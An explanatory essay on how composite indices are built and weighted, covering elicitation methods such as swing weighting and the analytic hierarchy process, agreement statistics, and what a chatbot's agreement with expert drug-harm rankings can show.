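# What agreement with an expert index shows when the index's weights are disputed

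## What a composite index is and what it means to agree with one

A composite index is a single score that combines several criteria. Its builders choose the criteria, put them on a common scale, give each one a weight and add up the results. The United Nations publishes such an index for human development, and panels of experts have built others that rank drugs by harm. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) cites a review that listed more than 160 composite indices, most often for comparing countries.

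Researchers also use these indices to test AI systems. In *Assessment of drug harm by final-year medical students and ChatGPT*, Näslund, Ott and colleagues (2026) found that ChatGPT's ratings of recreational drugs were closer to the rankings of expert panels than the students' ratings were. The panels' rankings depend partly on what the experts know about each drug and partly on how much they think each kind of harm matters, so a second panel with the same knowledge could rank the drugs differently. We therefore need to know how the panels produced their rankings before we can say what ChatGPT's agreement with them shows.

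### How an index comes about

The OECD handbook describes ten steps in building a composite index, from a theoretical framework to the presentation of results. *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing* (da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues, 2026) groups the core of the work into four stages: selecting and measuring the criteria, normalising them, weighting them and aggregating them.

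In most composite indices, the criteria make up the thing being measured, so dropping one changes what the index measures. Da Silva Vieira and colleagues call this formative measurement. By contrast, if doctors measure a fever with three thermometers and discard one, the fever is still the same. The British drug panel of 2007 used nine criteria and its successor of 2010 used 16. Strictly speaking, "harm" in the second ranking is therefore a different quantity from "harm" in the first, even where both rankings put a drug in the same place.

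Each item then needs a score on each criterion. Some scores come from statistics, such as a country's mean years of schooling or its patents per head. Others come from people who rate the item.

Raw scores come in different units, so measures such as years of schooling and patents must be normalised, or put on one scale, before they can be added. The min-max method subtracts the lowest value in the set from each score and divides the result by the difference between the highest and lowest values. In the OECD handbook's data, mean years of schooling range from 7.1 in Singapore and Slovenia to 12 in the United States, so Finland, with 10 years, gets (10 − 7.1) / (12 − 7.1) = 0.59. Standardising instead measures how many standard deviations a country lies from the average, and ranking keeps the order of the countries but not the distances between them.

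This rescaling can change the result. The handbook gives a toy index of temperature and humidity for two countries, which divides each value by the higher of the two countries' values and averages the results. One country's index rises slightly from 2003 to 2004 when temperatures are in Celsius, but falls slightly when the same temperatures are in Fahrenheit. Min-max scores don't have this weakness, but they depend on which items are in the set. Adding one country with very little schooling would raise the score of nearly every other country.

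A weight is the number that multiplies a criterion's score before the scores are added into the total. By convention, the weights sum to 1. A few measures take their weights from outside the index. Gross domestic product, for example, adds up very different goods using their relative prices as weights. There are no such prices for drug harm or democracy. Index builders either derive weights from statistical patterns in the data or ask people for them, and the OECD handbook concludes that, whatever the method, "weights are essentially value judgements". It also notes that most composite indices give every criterion the same weight. Equal weighting is also a judgement, and sometimes an accidental one. If an index has six criteria about health and two about income, equal weighting gives health three quarters of the total weight.

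The last stage is the aggregation rule, the formula that turns weighted scores into one number. The commonest rule is the weighted arithmetic mean:

I = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ = Σ wₖxₖ, where no wₖ is negative and Σ wₖ = 1

Here xₖ is the item's normalised score on criterion k and wₖ is that criterion's weight. Some indices use a different rule. The Human Development Index, for example, uses a geometric mean, which lowers the result for a country whose scores are very uneven across criteria.

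An invented example applies the formula to three substances, each scored on three criteria from 0 (no harm) to 100 (the most harmful of the three substances). The last two columns give the index under two sets of weights, with the weights in each set listed in the order of the criteria.

| Substance | Mortality | Dependence | Economic cost | Index with weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | Index with weights 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 |
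|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 50 | 20 | 69 | 45 |
| B | 40 | 60 | 100 | 58 | 76 |
| C | 0 | 100 | 0 | 30 | 30 |

For substance A, the first set of weights gives 0.5 × 100 + 0.3 × 50 + 0.2 × 20 = 69, which makes A the most harmful substance, with B second. Shifting weight from mortality to economic cost puts B first by a wide margin, even though no one's judgment of any substance's properties has changed.

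### Expert scores and expert weights

Experts can provide the scores, which rate how bad a given drug is on each criterion, or the weights, which set how much each criterion counts relative to the others. The phrase "expert ranking" doesn't make clear which of these the experts provided.

An expert who scores a drug's mortality at 40 out of 100 relies on toxicology and death records, and better records could show that the score is wrong. The evidence may be thin, and the expert may be guessing, but the guess is about a matter of fact. Two experts can accept every score in the table above and still disagree about A and B because they weight the criteria differently. One may care most about deaths and the other about harm to people other than the user, and more data on the substances would not settle that disagreement. The distinction between scores and weights isn't perfectly sharp, since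 scoring a broad criterion such as "damage to family life" already involves some weighing, but it still matters.

The best-known drug rankings use experts both to score the drugs and to weight the criteria. *Toward an Improved Multi-Criteria Drug Harm Assessment Process and Evidence-Based Drug Policies* recounts how the psychiatrist David Nutt and his colleagues revised their method for the 2010 ranking. On each criterion, the most harmful drug got 100 points, and 0 meant no harm of that kind. The experts then compared the 100-point drugs across criteria to decide how much each criterion should count relative to the others, and the published ranking combines these weights with the scores.

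V-Dem, a democracy research project based at the University of Gothenburg, divides the work differently. Its country experts answer questions on fixed scales. One question asks about media bias against opposition parties, on a scale from 0, for media that cover only the official party, to 4, for media that cover all newsworthy parties more or less impartially. According to V-Dem, several experts, typically five or more, rate each indicator, and a statistical model combines their ratings and corrects for some experts using the scale more severely than others. The indicators then feed into lower-level, mid-level and high-level indices, following a hierarchy published in V-Dem (2026). The people who designed the index decided how much media bias counts towards electoral democracy, and an expert's rating of a country does not change that.

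What a comparison tests depends on which layer the researcher picks. If a language model answers V-Dem's questions one at a time, the researcher is comparing it with expert scores alone. A researcher who asks a chatbot for a single number for each drug's overall harm is comparing it with scores and weights together, and can't tell from that number what the chatbot assumed about either.

### Statistics of agreement

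The reference is the outside standard to which a researcher compares the system's judgements, and it need not be the truth. In *Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes*, Weidmann, Faulborn and García (2025) call the gap between models and V-Dem's experts a "difference" rather than an "error", on the ground that nobody knows the true value.

Agreement, broadly, is any statistic that measures how closely a system's scores or ranks match the reference. Four such statistics are common.

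The Pearson correlation compares scores. For each item it takes the distance from the average in both sets of scores, multiplies the two distances, and adds up the products:

r = Σ (xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / [(n − 1) × SD(x) × SD(y)]

Here n is the number of items and SD is the standard deviation. Dividing by the standard deviations keeps r between −1 and 1. r is 1 whenever the points lie on a rising straight line, whatever the line's height or slope, so adding 15 to all of a system's scores, or doubling them, does not change r.

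The Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation of the ranks. Without ties it reduces to ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the gap between an item's two ranks.

Kendall's tau works with pairs of items. Take every possible pair and check whether the two rankings put it in the same order. With C pairs that agree and D that disagree,

τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

where the denominator is the total number of pairs. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1. The OECD handbook illustrates this with eight people whom someone has ranked once by height and once by weight. There are 28 pairs, of which 22 agree and 6 disagree, so tau is 16/28, or 0.57. Tau also has a plain reading that the other correlations lack: pick two of these people at random, and the chance that the taller is also the heavier is 22 in 28, about 79%. The Spearman correlation for the same eight people is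 0.74. Neither figure is wrong, but a reader who sets one study's tau beside another study's rho will think the second system did better when it may not have.

Because tau counts pairs, it directly reflects how a change of weights alters a ranking. Suppose a chatbot ranks the three invented substances in the order A, B, C. Its tau is 1 against the index with the first set of weights. The second set swaps one of the three pairs in the index, so the same chatbot answer then has a tau of (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33.

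The fourth statistic is the mean difference in level, which is the system's score minus the reference score, averaged over all items. It shows whether the system scores higher or lower than the reference on average, which no correlation can show. The next table gives the scores of three imaginary systems on four items.

| | Reference | System 1 | System 2 | System 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item P | 20 | 35 | 10 | 80 |
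| Item Q | 40 | 55 | 12 | 60 |
| Item R | 60 | 75 | 14 | 40 |
| Item S | 80 | 95 | 90 | 20 |
| Pearson correlation | | 1.00 | 0.80 | −1.00 |
| Spearman correlation and Kendall's tau | | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| Mean difference | | +15 | −18.5 | 0 |

System 1 correlates perfectly with the reference on every measure, but it scores every item 15 points too high. A regulator who acted on any score above 50 would act on two items using the reference scores and three using System 1's. System 2 also ranks the items correctly, but it squeezes P, Q and R together at the bottom, which lowers the Pearson correlation without affecting the rank correlations. System 3 reverses the order of the items, yet its mean difference from the reference is zero.

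Radiologists often have several people grade the same images, so they know this problem well. In *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025) warn that a correlation can be close to 1 even when two raters agree poorly, and they advise against using correlation in place of proper agreement measures. They use "agreement" only when the scores themselves match, and "consistency" when one rater is always stricter but orders the images in much the same way.

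The offset in the table is also realistic. Weidmann and colleagues tested two models that were current in 2024, and both models' ratings correlated positively with V-Dem's expert codes. But on average, GPT-4o rated countries 0.28 points lower than the experts did, and Llama-3.1 rated them 0.5 points higher, on scales only a few points long.

Which statistic to use depends on what the index is for. Someone who wants to know which of two drugs is worse needs the order, while someone who wants to know whether officials in a country embezzle "occasionally" or "often" needs the level. Sometimes the scales also limit the choice. If a chatbot rates drugs from 1 to 10 and a panel's index runs from 0 to 100, the mean difference has no meaning until someone rescales one of them, and how they do so can change the result.

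### Why researchers use expert indices as references

No instrument measures the overall harm of a drug, so estimates of it can't be checked the way a weather forecast can be checked against the next day's weather. Näslund and colleagues say they used the panels because expert consensus is the best benchmark available without objective comparative measures of overall harm. They also caution that ChatGPT's similarity to the panels does not make its answers more valid. Geijer and colleagues describe the same problem in studies of image quality, where validity is hard to assess without a reference standard, so researchers compare raters with one another instead.

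An index is also convenient because it is public, numerical and complete, and it covers more items than a research team could afford to have experts judge afresh. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), which tests language models on seven replications in political science, could draw on 9,041 V-Dem codes for 2023 alone. But the codes were public before those models were trained, so a model may partly be reproducing codes from its training data instead of judging the countries.

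The lack of a measured outcome affects some parts of an index more than others. Coroners count deaths, and economists can estimate at least some of the costs, so a researcher could check a chatbot's beliefs about a drug's mortality against records without using the panel. But no record shows how many points of economic cost should offset one point of mortality. A chatbot's overall ranking depends partly on how it makes that tradeoff, which a researcher can compare only with the tradeoff a particular panel chose.

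## How expert judgements are turned into weights

Few experts join a panel with a number in mind for how much economic cost should offset mortality. Weight elicitation is the process of asking them questions and calculating weights from their answers. The choice of questions matters because different questions can produce different weights for the same person.

The most common weighting technique varies by field. *The application of multi-criteria decision analysis* (Su, Zhi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 82 studies of the value of drugs, which used 11 weighting techniques, most often swing weighting. The analytic hierarchy process is the most common in studies of health emergencies, used in 38.6% of those reviewed in *Use of multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA) to support decision-making during health emergencies*.

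### Sharing out points and rating criteria

In budget allocation, each expert divides 100 points among the criteria, and the analyst averages the results. An expert who gives 50 points to mortality, 30 to dependence and 20 to economic cost has stated weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The method is quick and easy to explain, but it relies on experts keeping all the criteria in mind at once and meaning the same thing by "importance". The OECD handbook warns that experts become inconsistent when there are more than ten criteria. They may also reward urgency instead of importance, for example by giving extra points to ozone emissions because they think governments have neglected the problem.

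How a list divides a topic can also affect how many points the topic gets. People tend to give health more points in total when the list has "deaths", "injuries" and "chronic illness" than when it has one entry for health. Psychologists call this splitting bias. *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning* (2025) lists a 1988 test of this bias in which 256 business students evaluated a future job, with the objectives split in different ways.

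Direct rating is easier still. Experts rate each criterion separately, say from 1 to 10, and the analyst divides each rating by the total. The weakness is that experts don't have to trade one criterion off against another. An expert who thinks everything matters and rates three criteria 10, 9 and 8 ends up with weights of 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30, which are close to equal. The scale also limits how much the weights can differ. On a scale from 1 to 5, no criterion can get more than five times the weight of another, whatever the expert believes.

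### The analytic hierarchy process

In the analytic hierarchy process, which Thomas Saaty developed, an expert compares criteria in pairs, judging which is more important and by how much on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important). Suppose an expert judges A to be 3 times as important as B, B to be 3 times as important as C, and A to be 5 times as important as C. The analyst enters these judgements in a matrix, with their reciprocals below the diagonal.

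| | A | B | C | Geometric mean of row | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 5 | 2.47 | 0.64 |
| B | 1/3 | 1 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.26 |
| C | 1/5 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.41 | 0.10 |

The geometric mean of A's row is the cube root of 1 × 3 × 5, or 2.47. The three means sum to 3.87, and dividing each by that sum gives the weights. Saaty's own method uses the matrix's principal eigenvector, which gives the same weights when there are three criteria. With more criteria, the choice of calculation can also affect the weights. Blanquero, Carrizosa and Conde (2003) point out that different procedures yield different weights from the same comparisons.

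The expert's three answers don't quite fit together. If A is 3 times as important as B, and B is 3 times as important as C, then A should be 9 times as important as C, not 5. The consistency ratio measures the size of such contradictions. The analyst first finds the matrix's largest eigenvalue, λ, which equals the number of criteria, n, when the answers are perfectly consistent. Here λ is about 3.039, so

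consistency index = (λ − n) / (n − 1) = (3.039 − 3) / 2 ≈ 0.019

Dividing the consistency index by 0.58, the average index for random three-by-three matrices, gives a consistency ratio of about 0.03. Ratios up to 0.1 are acceptable by the usual rule of thumb, and some analysts accept ratios up to 0.2. Experts' ratios often exceed both limits. *Step 5* (d'Hombres, 2019) describes a survey in which scientists at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre compared the eight criteria of the Technology Achievement Index, which ranks countries. Their ratios ranged from 0.011 to 0.455.

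A low ratio shows that an expert's answers are consistent with one another, not that the weights are right. If the expert above had reversed every judgement, so that C was 5 times as important as A, the ratio would still be 0.03, but the weights would be 0.10, 0.26 and 0.64. An expert who answered "equally important" every time without considering the questions would get a perfect ratio of zero. A high ratio isn't always the expert's fault. Kovacic notes in *Step 5* that someone who judges A to be 4 times as important as B, and B to be 4 times as important as C, would have to rate A as 16 times as important as C to be consistent, but the scale stops at 9. Ishizaka and Siraj's *Are multi-criteria decision-making tools useful?* compared three decision tools in an experiment with incentives and found that the inconsistency of people's judgements had no effect on how useful the tools were.

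How words are converted into numbers may matter more. Experts using this method often pick phrases rather than numbers. The standard scale converts "slightly more important" to 3 and "strongly more important" to 5. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1997), in *On the convergence of multiattribute weighting methods*, also tested a "balanced" scale, which converts the same phrases to 1.5 and 2.33. If our expert had chosen those phrases, the balanced scale would lower A's weight from 0.64 to 0.48. The other two weights would be 0.31 and 0.21, and the consistency ratio would be almost zero.

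The method also requires many comparisons. With n criteria there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 8 criteria need 28 comparisons and 14 need 91. *Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA) Models in Health Technology Assessment of Orphan Drugs* (Baran-Kooiker, Czech and Kooiker, 2018) describes a Dutch study in which health economics students found the comparisons difficult and their answers had poor consistency ratios.

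### Swing weighting and the range of a scale

Experts can't meaningfully compare the importance of deaths and money without knowing how many deaths and how much money are involved. Swing weighting specifies those amounts. The analyst describes an imaginary item that is at its worst on every criterion and asks which criterion the expert would most like to move to its best level. The analyst gives that move, or swing, 100 points. The expert then picks the next most valuable swing and gives it fewer points, such as 50 if it matters half as much, and does the same for the remaining criteria. Dividing each criterion's points by the total gives its weight. For an index of harm, such as the 2010 British drug ranking, each swing runs from no harm to the level of the most harmful item on that criterion.

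Each weight applies to a particular range of its criterion and should change if that range changes. Suppose a harm index has two criteria, deaths per 10,000 users (from 0 to 10) and public cost per user (from €0 to €1,000). An expert gives 100 points to the full swing in deaths and 50 to the full swing in cost, so the weights are 0.67 and 0.33. These weights imply that one extra death per 10,000 users is as bad as €200 of extra cost per user.

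Now someone adds a drug that costs €2,000 per user. The cost scale must extend to €2,000, which doubles its swing. If the expert still thinks one death per 10,000 users is as bad as €200 per user, the cost swing now gets 100 points, and both weights become 0.5. The next table shows how this affects two of the original drugs. Drug X causes 4 deaths per 10,000 users and costs €200 per user, while drug Y causes 2 deaths and costs €700.

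| Cost range | Weights (deaths, cost) | Harm score of X | Harm score of Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| €0 to €1,000 | 0.67, 0.33 | 33 | 37 |
| €0 to €2,000, old weights | 0.67, 0.33 | 30 | 25 |
| €0 to €2,000, adjusted weights | 0.50, 0.50 | 25 | 27.5 |

If the expert keeps the old weights, X overtakes Y even though neither drug has changed. Each euro now counts for half as much, so one death per 10,000 users is equivalent to €400 per user.

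People often fail to make this adjustment. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen cite a 1995 experiment by Fischer in which direct weights were insensitive to the range, while swing weights reflected it better. This is a good reason to prefer swing weighting, but the method also has problems. Experts have to imagine items that don't exist. The final step is still a rating exercise, so they can give several swings nearly the same number of points. And because experts compare only the two ends of each scale, the analyst has to decide how to score the levels in between.

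### Inferring weights from choices

Conjoint analysis works backwards from people's overall preferences, so no one has to state a weight. The analyst describes whole items, each with a level on every criterion, and asks people to rank them or choose between them. When people choose, this is a discrete choice experiment. A statistical model then estimates how much each level adds to an item's appeal, V. In the standard model, the probability of choosing item X over item Y is

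P(X) = e^V(X) / (e^V(X) + e^V(Y))

The analyst finds the values for each criterion's levels that best fit all the experts' choices. A criterion's weight is the difference in value between its best and worst levels, divided by the sum of these differences across all criteria. The weight therefore depends on the range between those levels, as in swing weighting.

Whichello, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Discrete choice experiment versus swing-weighting*, used both methods to learn what 459 Dutch adults with diabetes wanted from a glucose monitor. In the choice experiment, each patient made 12 choices between devices that differed on seven criteria. The estimated appeal of a device rose from −1.93 at €250 a month to 1.73 at €25, a gap of about 3.65. Dividing that gap by the sum of the gaps for all seven criteria, about 6.9, gives cost a weight of about 0.53.

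Discrete choice models usually assume that an option's overall value is the sum of what each criterion contributes, and that people consider every criterion, though a tired respondent may only look at the price. They also need many respondents, so most expert panels are too small to use them, and they can only handle a few criteria. Because of this last limit, a European project described in *Strengthening the evidence-base of integrated care for people with multi-morbidity in Europe* used discrete choice for a core set of outcomes and swing weighting for the full list.

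### Weights without expert judgements

Some index builders don't ask anyone for weights. They usually weight every criterion equally. Kovacic lists the common justifications: equal weighting is simple, nobody knows which criteria matter most, or the people involved can't agree. On min-max scales, though, equal weights imply that moving from the worst value to the best matters equally on every criterion, so the tradeoffs between criteria depend on the ranges that happen to be in the data.

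Principal components analysis derives weights from the correlations between criteria. The analyst standardises the criteria, finds the weighted combination that varies most across the items, and rescales its coefficients to sum to 1. These become the weights. In one of Kovacic's examples, four environmental criteria have coefficients of 0.88, 0.83, 0.78 and 0.47, which become weights of 0.30, 0.28, 0.26 and 0.16. The last criterion gets the least weight because it correlates least with the others, regardless of its importance.

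Principal component analysis can produce weights that an index's builders would reject. The European Skills Index has three parts: skills development, skills activation and skills matching. Matching correlates weakly with the other two, so principal component analysis would give it a weight of only 0.23, whereas the builders gave it 0.40.

A third approach, "benefit of the doubt", gives each item the weights that make it look best. For each item c, the analyst chooses weights that maximise

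Σ wₖxₖ(c), subject to Σ wₖxₖ(j) ≤ 1 for every item j, and wₖ ≥ 0

so an item scores 1 if there are any weights under which no other item beats it. Governments like this because no country can complain that the weights were unfair to it. But the method may not separate the items at all. Take the three invented substances from the previous section, and let each have the weights that make it look most harmful. A puts all its weight on mortality, B on economic cost and C on dependence, and all three tie for first place. Analysts usually prevent such ties by limiting how far the weights can vary, but someone has to choose the limits, which brings judgement back in.

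### Whether the methods agree

The OECD handbook applied five methods to the same data on 23 countries from the Technology Achievement Index. The table shows where five of the countries ranked. The factor analysis used here is closely related to principal components analysis.

| Country | Equal weights | Factor analysis | Benefit of the doubt | Budget allocation | Analytic hierarchy process |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
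| Finland | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| South Korea | 5 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Netherlands | 6 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 11 |
| Singapore | 8 | 11 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Norway | 12 | 9 | 5 | 13 | 16 |

Finland ranks first under every weighting method compared, though it ties with the United States and Sweden under benefit of the doubt. Norway ranges from 5th to 16th. South Korea ranks second under the analytic hierarchy process because the experts' comparisons gave technology exports and university enrolment in science and related fields a combined weight of 0.46.

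A more direct test is to ask the same people twice, using a different method each time. Baran-Kooiker and colleagues describe a study by Fedyaeva and others, who interviewed 25 Russian health decision makers about ten criteria for evaluating drugs for rare diseases. They gave direct ratings in one interview and swing weights in another, seven days apart. With direct rating, the most important criterion was whether a treatment for the disease was available, and the least important was the burden on caregivers. With swing weighting, the most important was the treatment's effect on life expectancy, and the least important was the likelihood of adverse events. The sample was small, and some people may have changed their minds during the week, so the study can't show how much of the difference came from the method.

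Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen ran a larger test, with 407 participants, mostly students. Each participant named three jobs they might want, chose two to five criteria and weighted them using five methods in random order. The same job came first under all five methods for 69% of participants, and the full ranking of the three jobs stayed the same for 56%. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen suggest that the weights differ between methods because people choose their answers from a limited set of numbers, and each method leads them to a different set.

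The choice of weighting method changes a group's average weights much less than it changes an individual's. In *Does technique matter*, van Til, Groothuis-Oudshoorn and colleagues (2014) asked 60 students to weight 14 criteria for funding health treatments, once on a five-point scale and once with another method. The groups' average weights from the two methods correlated at 0.71 to 0.97, while a single student's two sets of weights correlated, on average, at only 0.43 to 0.66. When the team applied the weights to scores from an earlier study, the average overall value was about 46% of the maximum under every method, but with pairwise comparisons it ranged from 38% to 59% depending on the student. Only 15 students used each alternative method, so the exact figures are uncertain, but it makes sense that individual quirks would cancel out in an average.

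Results from expert panels can be similarly stable. In *Prioritisation of food-borne parasites in Europe, 2016*, Bouwknegt, Devleesschauwer and colleagues (2018) trained 35 parasitologists in direct rating and swing weighting and collected weights from them by both methods. The two sets of weights were similar. Replacing the experts' weights with equal ones left the top ten parasites largely unchanged, apart from a new entry in tenth place.

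But different methods don't always produce the same average weights. In the diabetes study, the choice experiment gave the most important criterion 14.9 times the weight of the least important, while swing weighting gave it only 1.4 times as much. Cost had the largest weight under both methods, but that weight was about 0.53 in the choice experiment and 0.17 in swing weighting. Over 55% of patients gave the same number of points to at least two swings, which partly explains why the swing weights were so even.

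Averaging across patients explains more of why the weights were nearly equal. Whichello and colleagues also calculated weights from each patient's ranking of the swings, ignoring the points, with a standard formula that gives the first of seven criteria about 18 times the weight of the last. The average weights were still nearly equal, and they concluded that this was probably a feature of swing weighting itself. But the formula makes every patient's weights very unequal, so the averages could be nearly equal only because patients ranked the criteria differently. Some may have had different priorities, and others may have been confused. Patients rated the swing task as harder to understand than the choice task, and 165 people dropped out during it, compared with 101 during the choice task.

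None of these experiments can show which method gives the right weights because, as van Til and colleagues note, there is no measure of a "true" weight to test them against. Researchers instead compare how easy the methods are to use or how sharply they separate the criteria. Whichello and colleagues preferred discrete choice partly because it produced larger differences between the weights, but larger differences are better only if people's priorities are that unequal.

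### Averaging separate answers or seeking consensus

The simplest way to combine several experts' weights is to average them. Because the index is a weighted sum, this gives the same result as building a separate index for each expert and averaging the scores. Suppose two experts hold the two sets of weights from the invented drug table. Drug A leads B by 69 to 58 on the first expert's index, but B leads by 76 to 45 on the second's. On the averaged index, B leads by 67 to 57. Both experts count equally, but the average matches the second expert's ranking because that expert's weights produce a bigger gap between the drugs.

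Averaging can also hide disagreement between groups of experts. For the Multidimensional Poverty Assessment Tool, 42 experts from ten countries divided points among the parts of each dimension of poverty. The Chinese experts' views differed greatly from the others' on ten of those parts, and Kovacic urges caution about averaging such answers.

The alternative is to have the experts discuss the weights. Baran-Kooiker and colleagues describe a workshop, led by Sussex, in which clinicians and health economists worked in small groups to divide 100 points among eight criteria for valuing drugs for rare diseases. The groups then compared their weights, discussed the main differences and could revise their answers. Where differences remained, everyone accepted an average. Discussion can clear up misunderstandings about what a criterion means, which averaging can't do. But the result may depend on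 who takes part. When representatives of patient groups went through the same process, they gave more weight to the daily lives of patients and carers.

The weights can also depend on how the organisers group people. Piniazhko and Nemeth had 20 people with healthcare backgrounds weight five criteria, first alone and then in groups of four. For cancer drugs, the average weight on burden of disease was 9.25 points out of 100 when people worked alone and 4.4 in groups. The groups still disagreed with each other after discussion, with one giving 5 points to a drug's therapeutic effect and another giving it 60.

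Organisers sometimes also adjust the final weights. For the Cultural and Creative Cities Monitor, which compares European cities, 17 experts in three groups weighted cultural vibrancy, the creative economy and the enabling environment. The groups' average weights were 43.3, 35.0 and 21.7. The published weights are 40, 40 and 20, which match one group's answer and no longer give cultural vibrancy more weight than the creative economy.

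A panel can record its members' judgements before they discuss them. In *Evaluation of dialysis centres*, patients, clinicians and managers worked in three independent subgroups. They divided 100 points among the criteria, held a structured debate, and then weighted the criteria again using both points and the analytic hierarchy process. Such a record lets readers see how much the debate changed the weights and whether the subgroups ended up agreeing, which a single set of published weights can't show.

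## What a weight does inside an index

The word "weight" can refer to three things in an index. Stated importance is how much the panel says a criterion matters. Readers tend to interpret weights this way, taking a criterion weighted 0.4 to matter twice as much as one weighted 0.2. The exchange rate between two criteria is the number of points on one that makes up for a point lost on the other. Effective influence is how much a criterion drives the differences between items in the finished index. A panel can call two criteria equally important and still produce an index in which one has far more influence than the other.

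### Weights as exchange rates

In a linear index, losing one point on criterion 1 lowers the total by w₁, and criterion 2 has to rise by w₁/w₂ points to restore it. The first set of weights in the invented drug table gave mortality 0.5 and economic cost 0.2, so one point of mortality is worth 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 points of economic cost, whatever the drug's scores. Munda and Nardo (2005), in *Constructing Consistent Composite Indicators*, derive this result and argue that the weights in a linear index can't mean anything else.

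These points are on normalised scales. With min-max scores, dividing each weight by its criterion's range gives the exchange rate in the original units. In the swing weighting example, €200 per user offset one extra death per 10,000 users.

Importance has no units, so it can't determine how much of one indicator offsets a change in another. Munda and Nardo imagine a sustainability index in which losing one percentage point of protected species offsets a gain of €100 million in GDP. If the builders switch to GDP per head, then in a country of a million people the same loss offsets a gain of €100 per head. The ratio of the species weight to the GDP weight has to fall from 100 million to 100, even though nobody's view of how much species or income matter has changed.

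When experts divide 100 points among indicators by importance, the index uses their answers as exchange rates between indicators, which the experts never considered. Munda and Nardo find this inconsistency in most composite indices. They recommend asking experts for the exchange rates directly. If an expert says that 10 points of mortality are as bad as 25 points of cost, then 10w₁ = 25w₂, and n − 1 such equations, together with the rule that weights sum to 1, determine all n weights. They say that only this method gives weights an unambiguous meaning. That seems too strong, since swing weighting also ties each weight to a stated range. They admit that their method is very hard to carry out and doesn't work when the scores are uncertain.

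The exchange rate between two items can vary even when their weights are fixed. Decancq and Lugo (2010) show in *Weights in multidimensional indices of well-being* that it is the product of the ratio of the weights, the ratio of the slopes of the two scoring scales, and a term that depends on the two items' current scores. In a linear index the last term drops out, but the slopes can still vary. If an index scores income by its logarithm, an extra €1,000 adds about nine times as much to the score of someone on €5,000 as to that of someone on €50,000.

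### Effective influence

A criterion can have a large weight and no effect on the ranking. If every drug on a list killed the same share of its users, mortality would add the same number of points to each drug, and doubling the weight on mortality would not change the order.

Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2013), in *Ratings and rankings*, measure effective influence as the share of the index's variance that would disappear, on average, if one could fix a criterion at a single value:

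S = Var(E[I | xₖ]) / Var(I)

Here E[I | xₖ] is the average index among items with a given score on criterion k. To estimate S, an analyst plots the index against the criterion, fits a curve through the points and divides the variance of the curve's heights by the variance of the index. If the curve is a straight line, S is the squared correlation between the criterion and the index.

Two features of the data can make S differ from the weights. One is the spread of the scores. Suppose three uncorrelated criteria have equal weights, but the first has a variance of 7 and the others each have a variance of 1. Then S is 7/9, or 0.78, for the first criterion and 1/9, or 0.11, for each of the others. Min-max scores generally have unequal variances, so this difference is common. Standardising the scores removes this effect.

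Standardising doesn't remove the other feature, correlation between criteria. Suppose a harm index gives equal weight to deaths, hospital admissions and economic cost, all standardised. Deaths and admissions correlate at 0.8, and cost is uncorrelated with both. The index, as the sum of the three, has a variance of 1 + 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.8 = 4.6. The covariance of deaths with the index is 1 + 0.8 + 0 = 1.8, so their squared correlation is 1.8² / 4.6 = 0.70. The figure is the same for admissions but only 1 / 4.6 = 0.22 for cost. These shares of variance add up to more than 1 because fixing deaths also removes much of the variation in admissions.

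In *Weights and importance in composite indicators*, Becker, Saisana and colleagues (2017) separate a criterion's own contribution to an index from the contribution that comes from its correlation with the other criteria. They predict the criterion from all the others, then measure how strongly the part they couldn't predict affects the index. The table shows the results of their method for the harm index. The last column gives the correlation between the full index and a version without that criterion.

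| Criterion | Weight | Effective influence | The criterion's own part | Correlation with the index without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 0.33 | 0.70 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| Admissions | 0.33 | 0.70 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| Economic cost | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.88 |

Deaths have over three times the effective influence of cost, yet leaving out cost would change the index more than leaving out deaths, because admissions can stand in for deaths but no other criterion can replace cost. S is therefore a good measure of how closely the index follows a criterion, but a poor guide to how much the index would change without it.

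A chatbot tested against this index would correlate with it at √0.70, or 0.84, if it judged drugs by deaths alone, but at only 0.47 if it judged them by cost alone. In either case, it would ignore two thirds of the stated weight.

### The gaps in real indices

Paruolo and colleagues compared weights with effective influence in six indices. For each index, they divided every criterion's weight by the largest weight, did the same with the values of S, and reported the largest gap between the two ratios. A gap of 0 means influence matches the weights exactly. The table shows the two criteria behind the largest gap in each index.

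| Index | Criteria | Stated weights | Effective influence | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human Development Index, 2010 | Income; life expectancy | 0.33; 0.33 | 0.90; 0.84 | 0.07 |
| Index of African Governance | Rule of law; human development | 0.20; 0.20 | 0.76; 0.50 | 0.34 |
| Shanghai university ranking | Articles in *Nature* and *Science*; performance per head | 0.20; 0.10 | 0.88; 0.76 | 0.36 |
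| Times Higher Education university ranking | Academics' opinions; recruiters' opinions | 0.40; 0.10 | 0.81; 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Human Development Index, 2009 | GDP per head; school enrolment | 0.33; 0.11 | 0.84; 0.81 | 0.63 |
| Sustainable Society Index | Use of resources; sustainable world | 0.29; 0.29 | 0.64; 0.06 | 0.91 |

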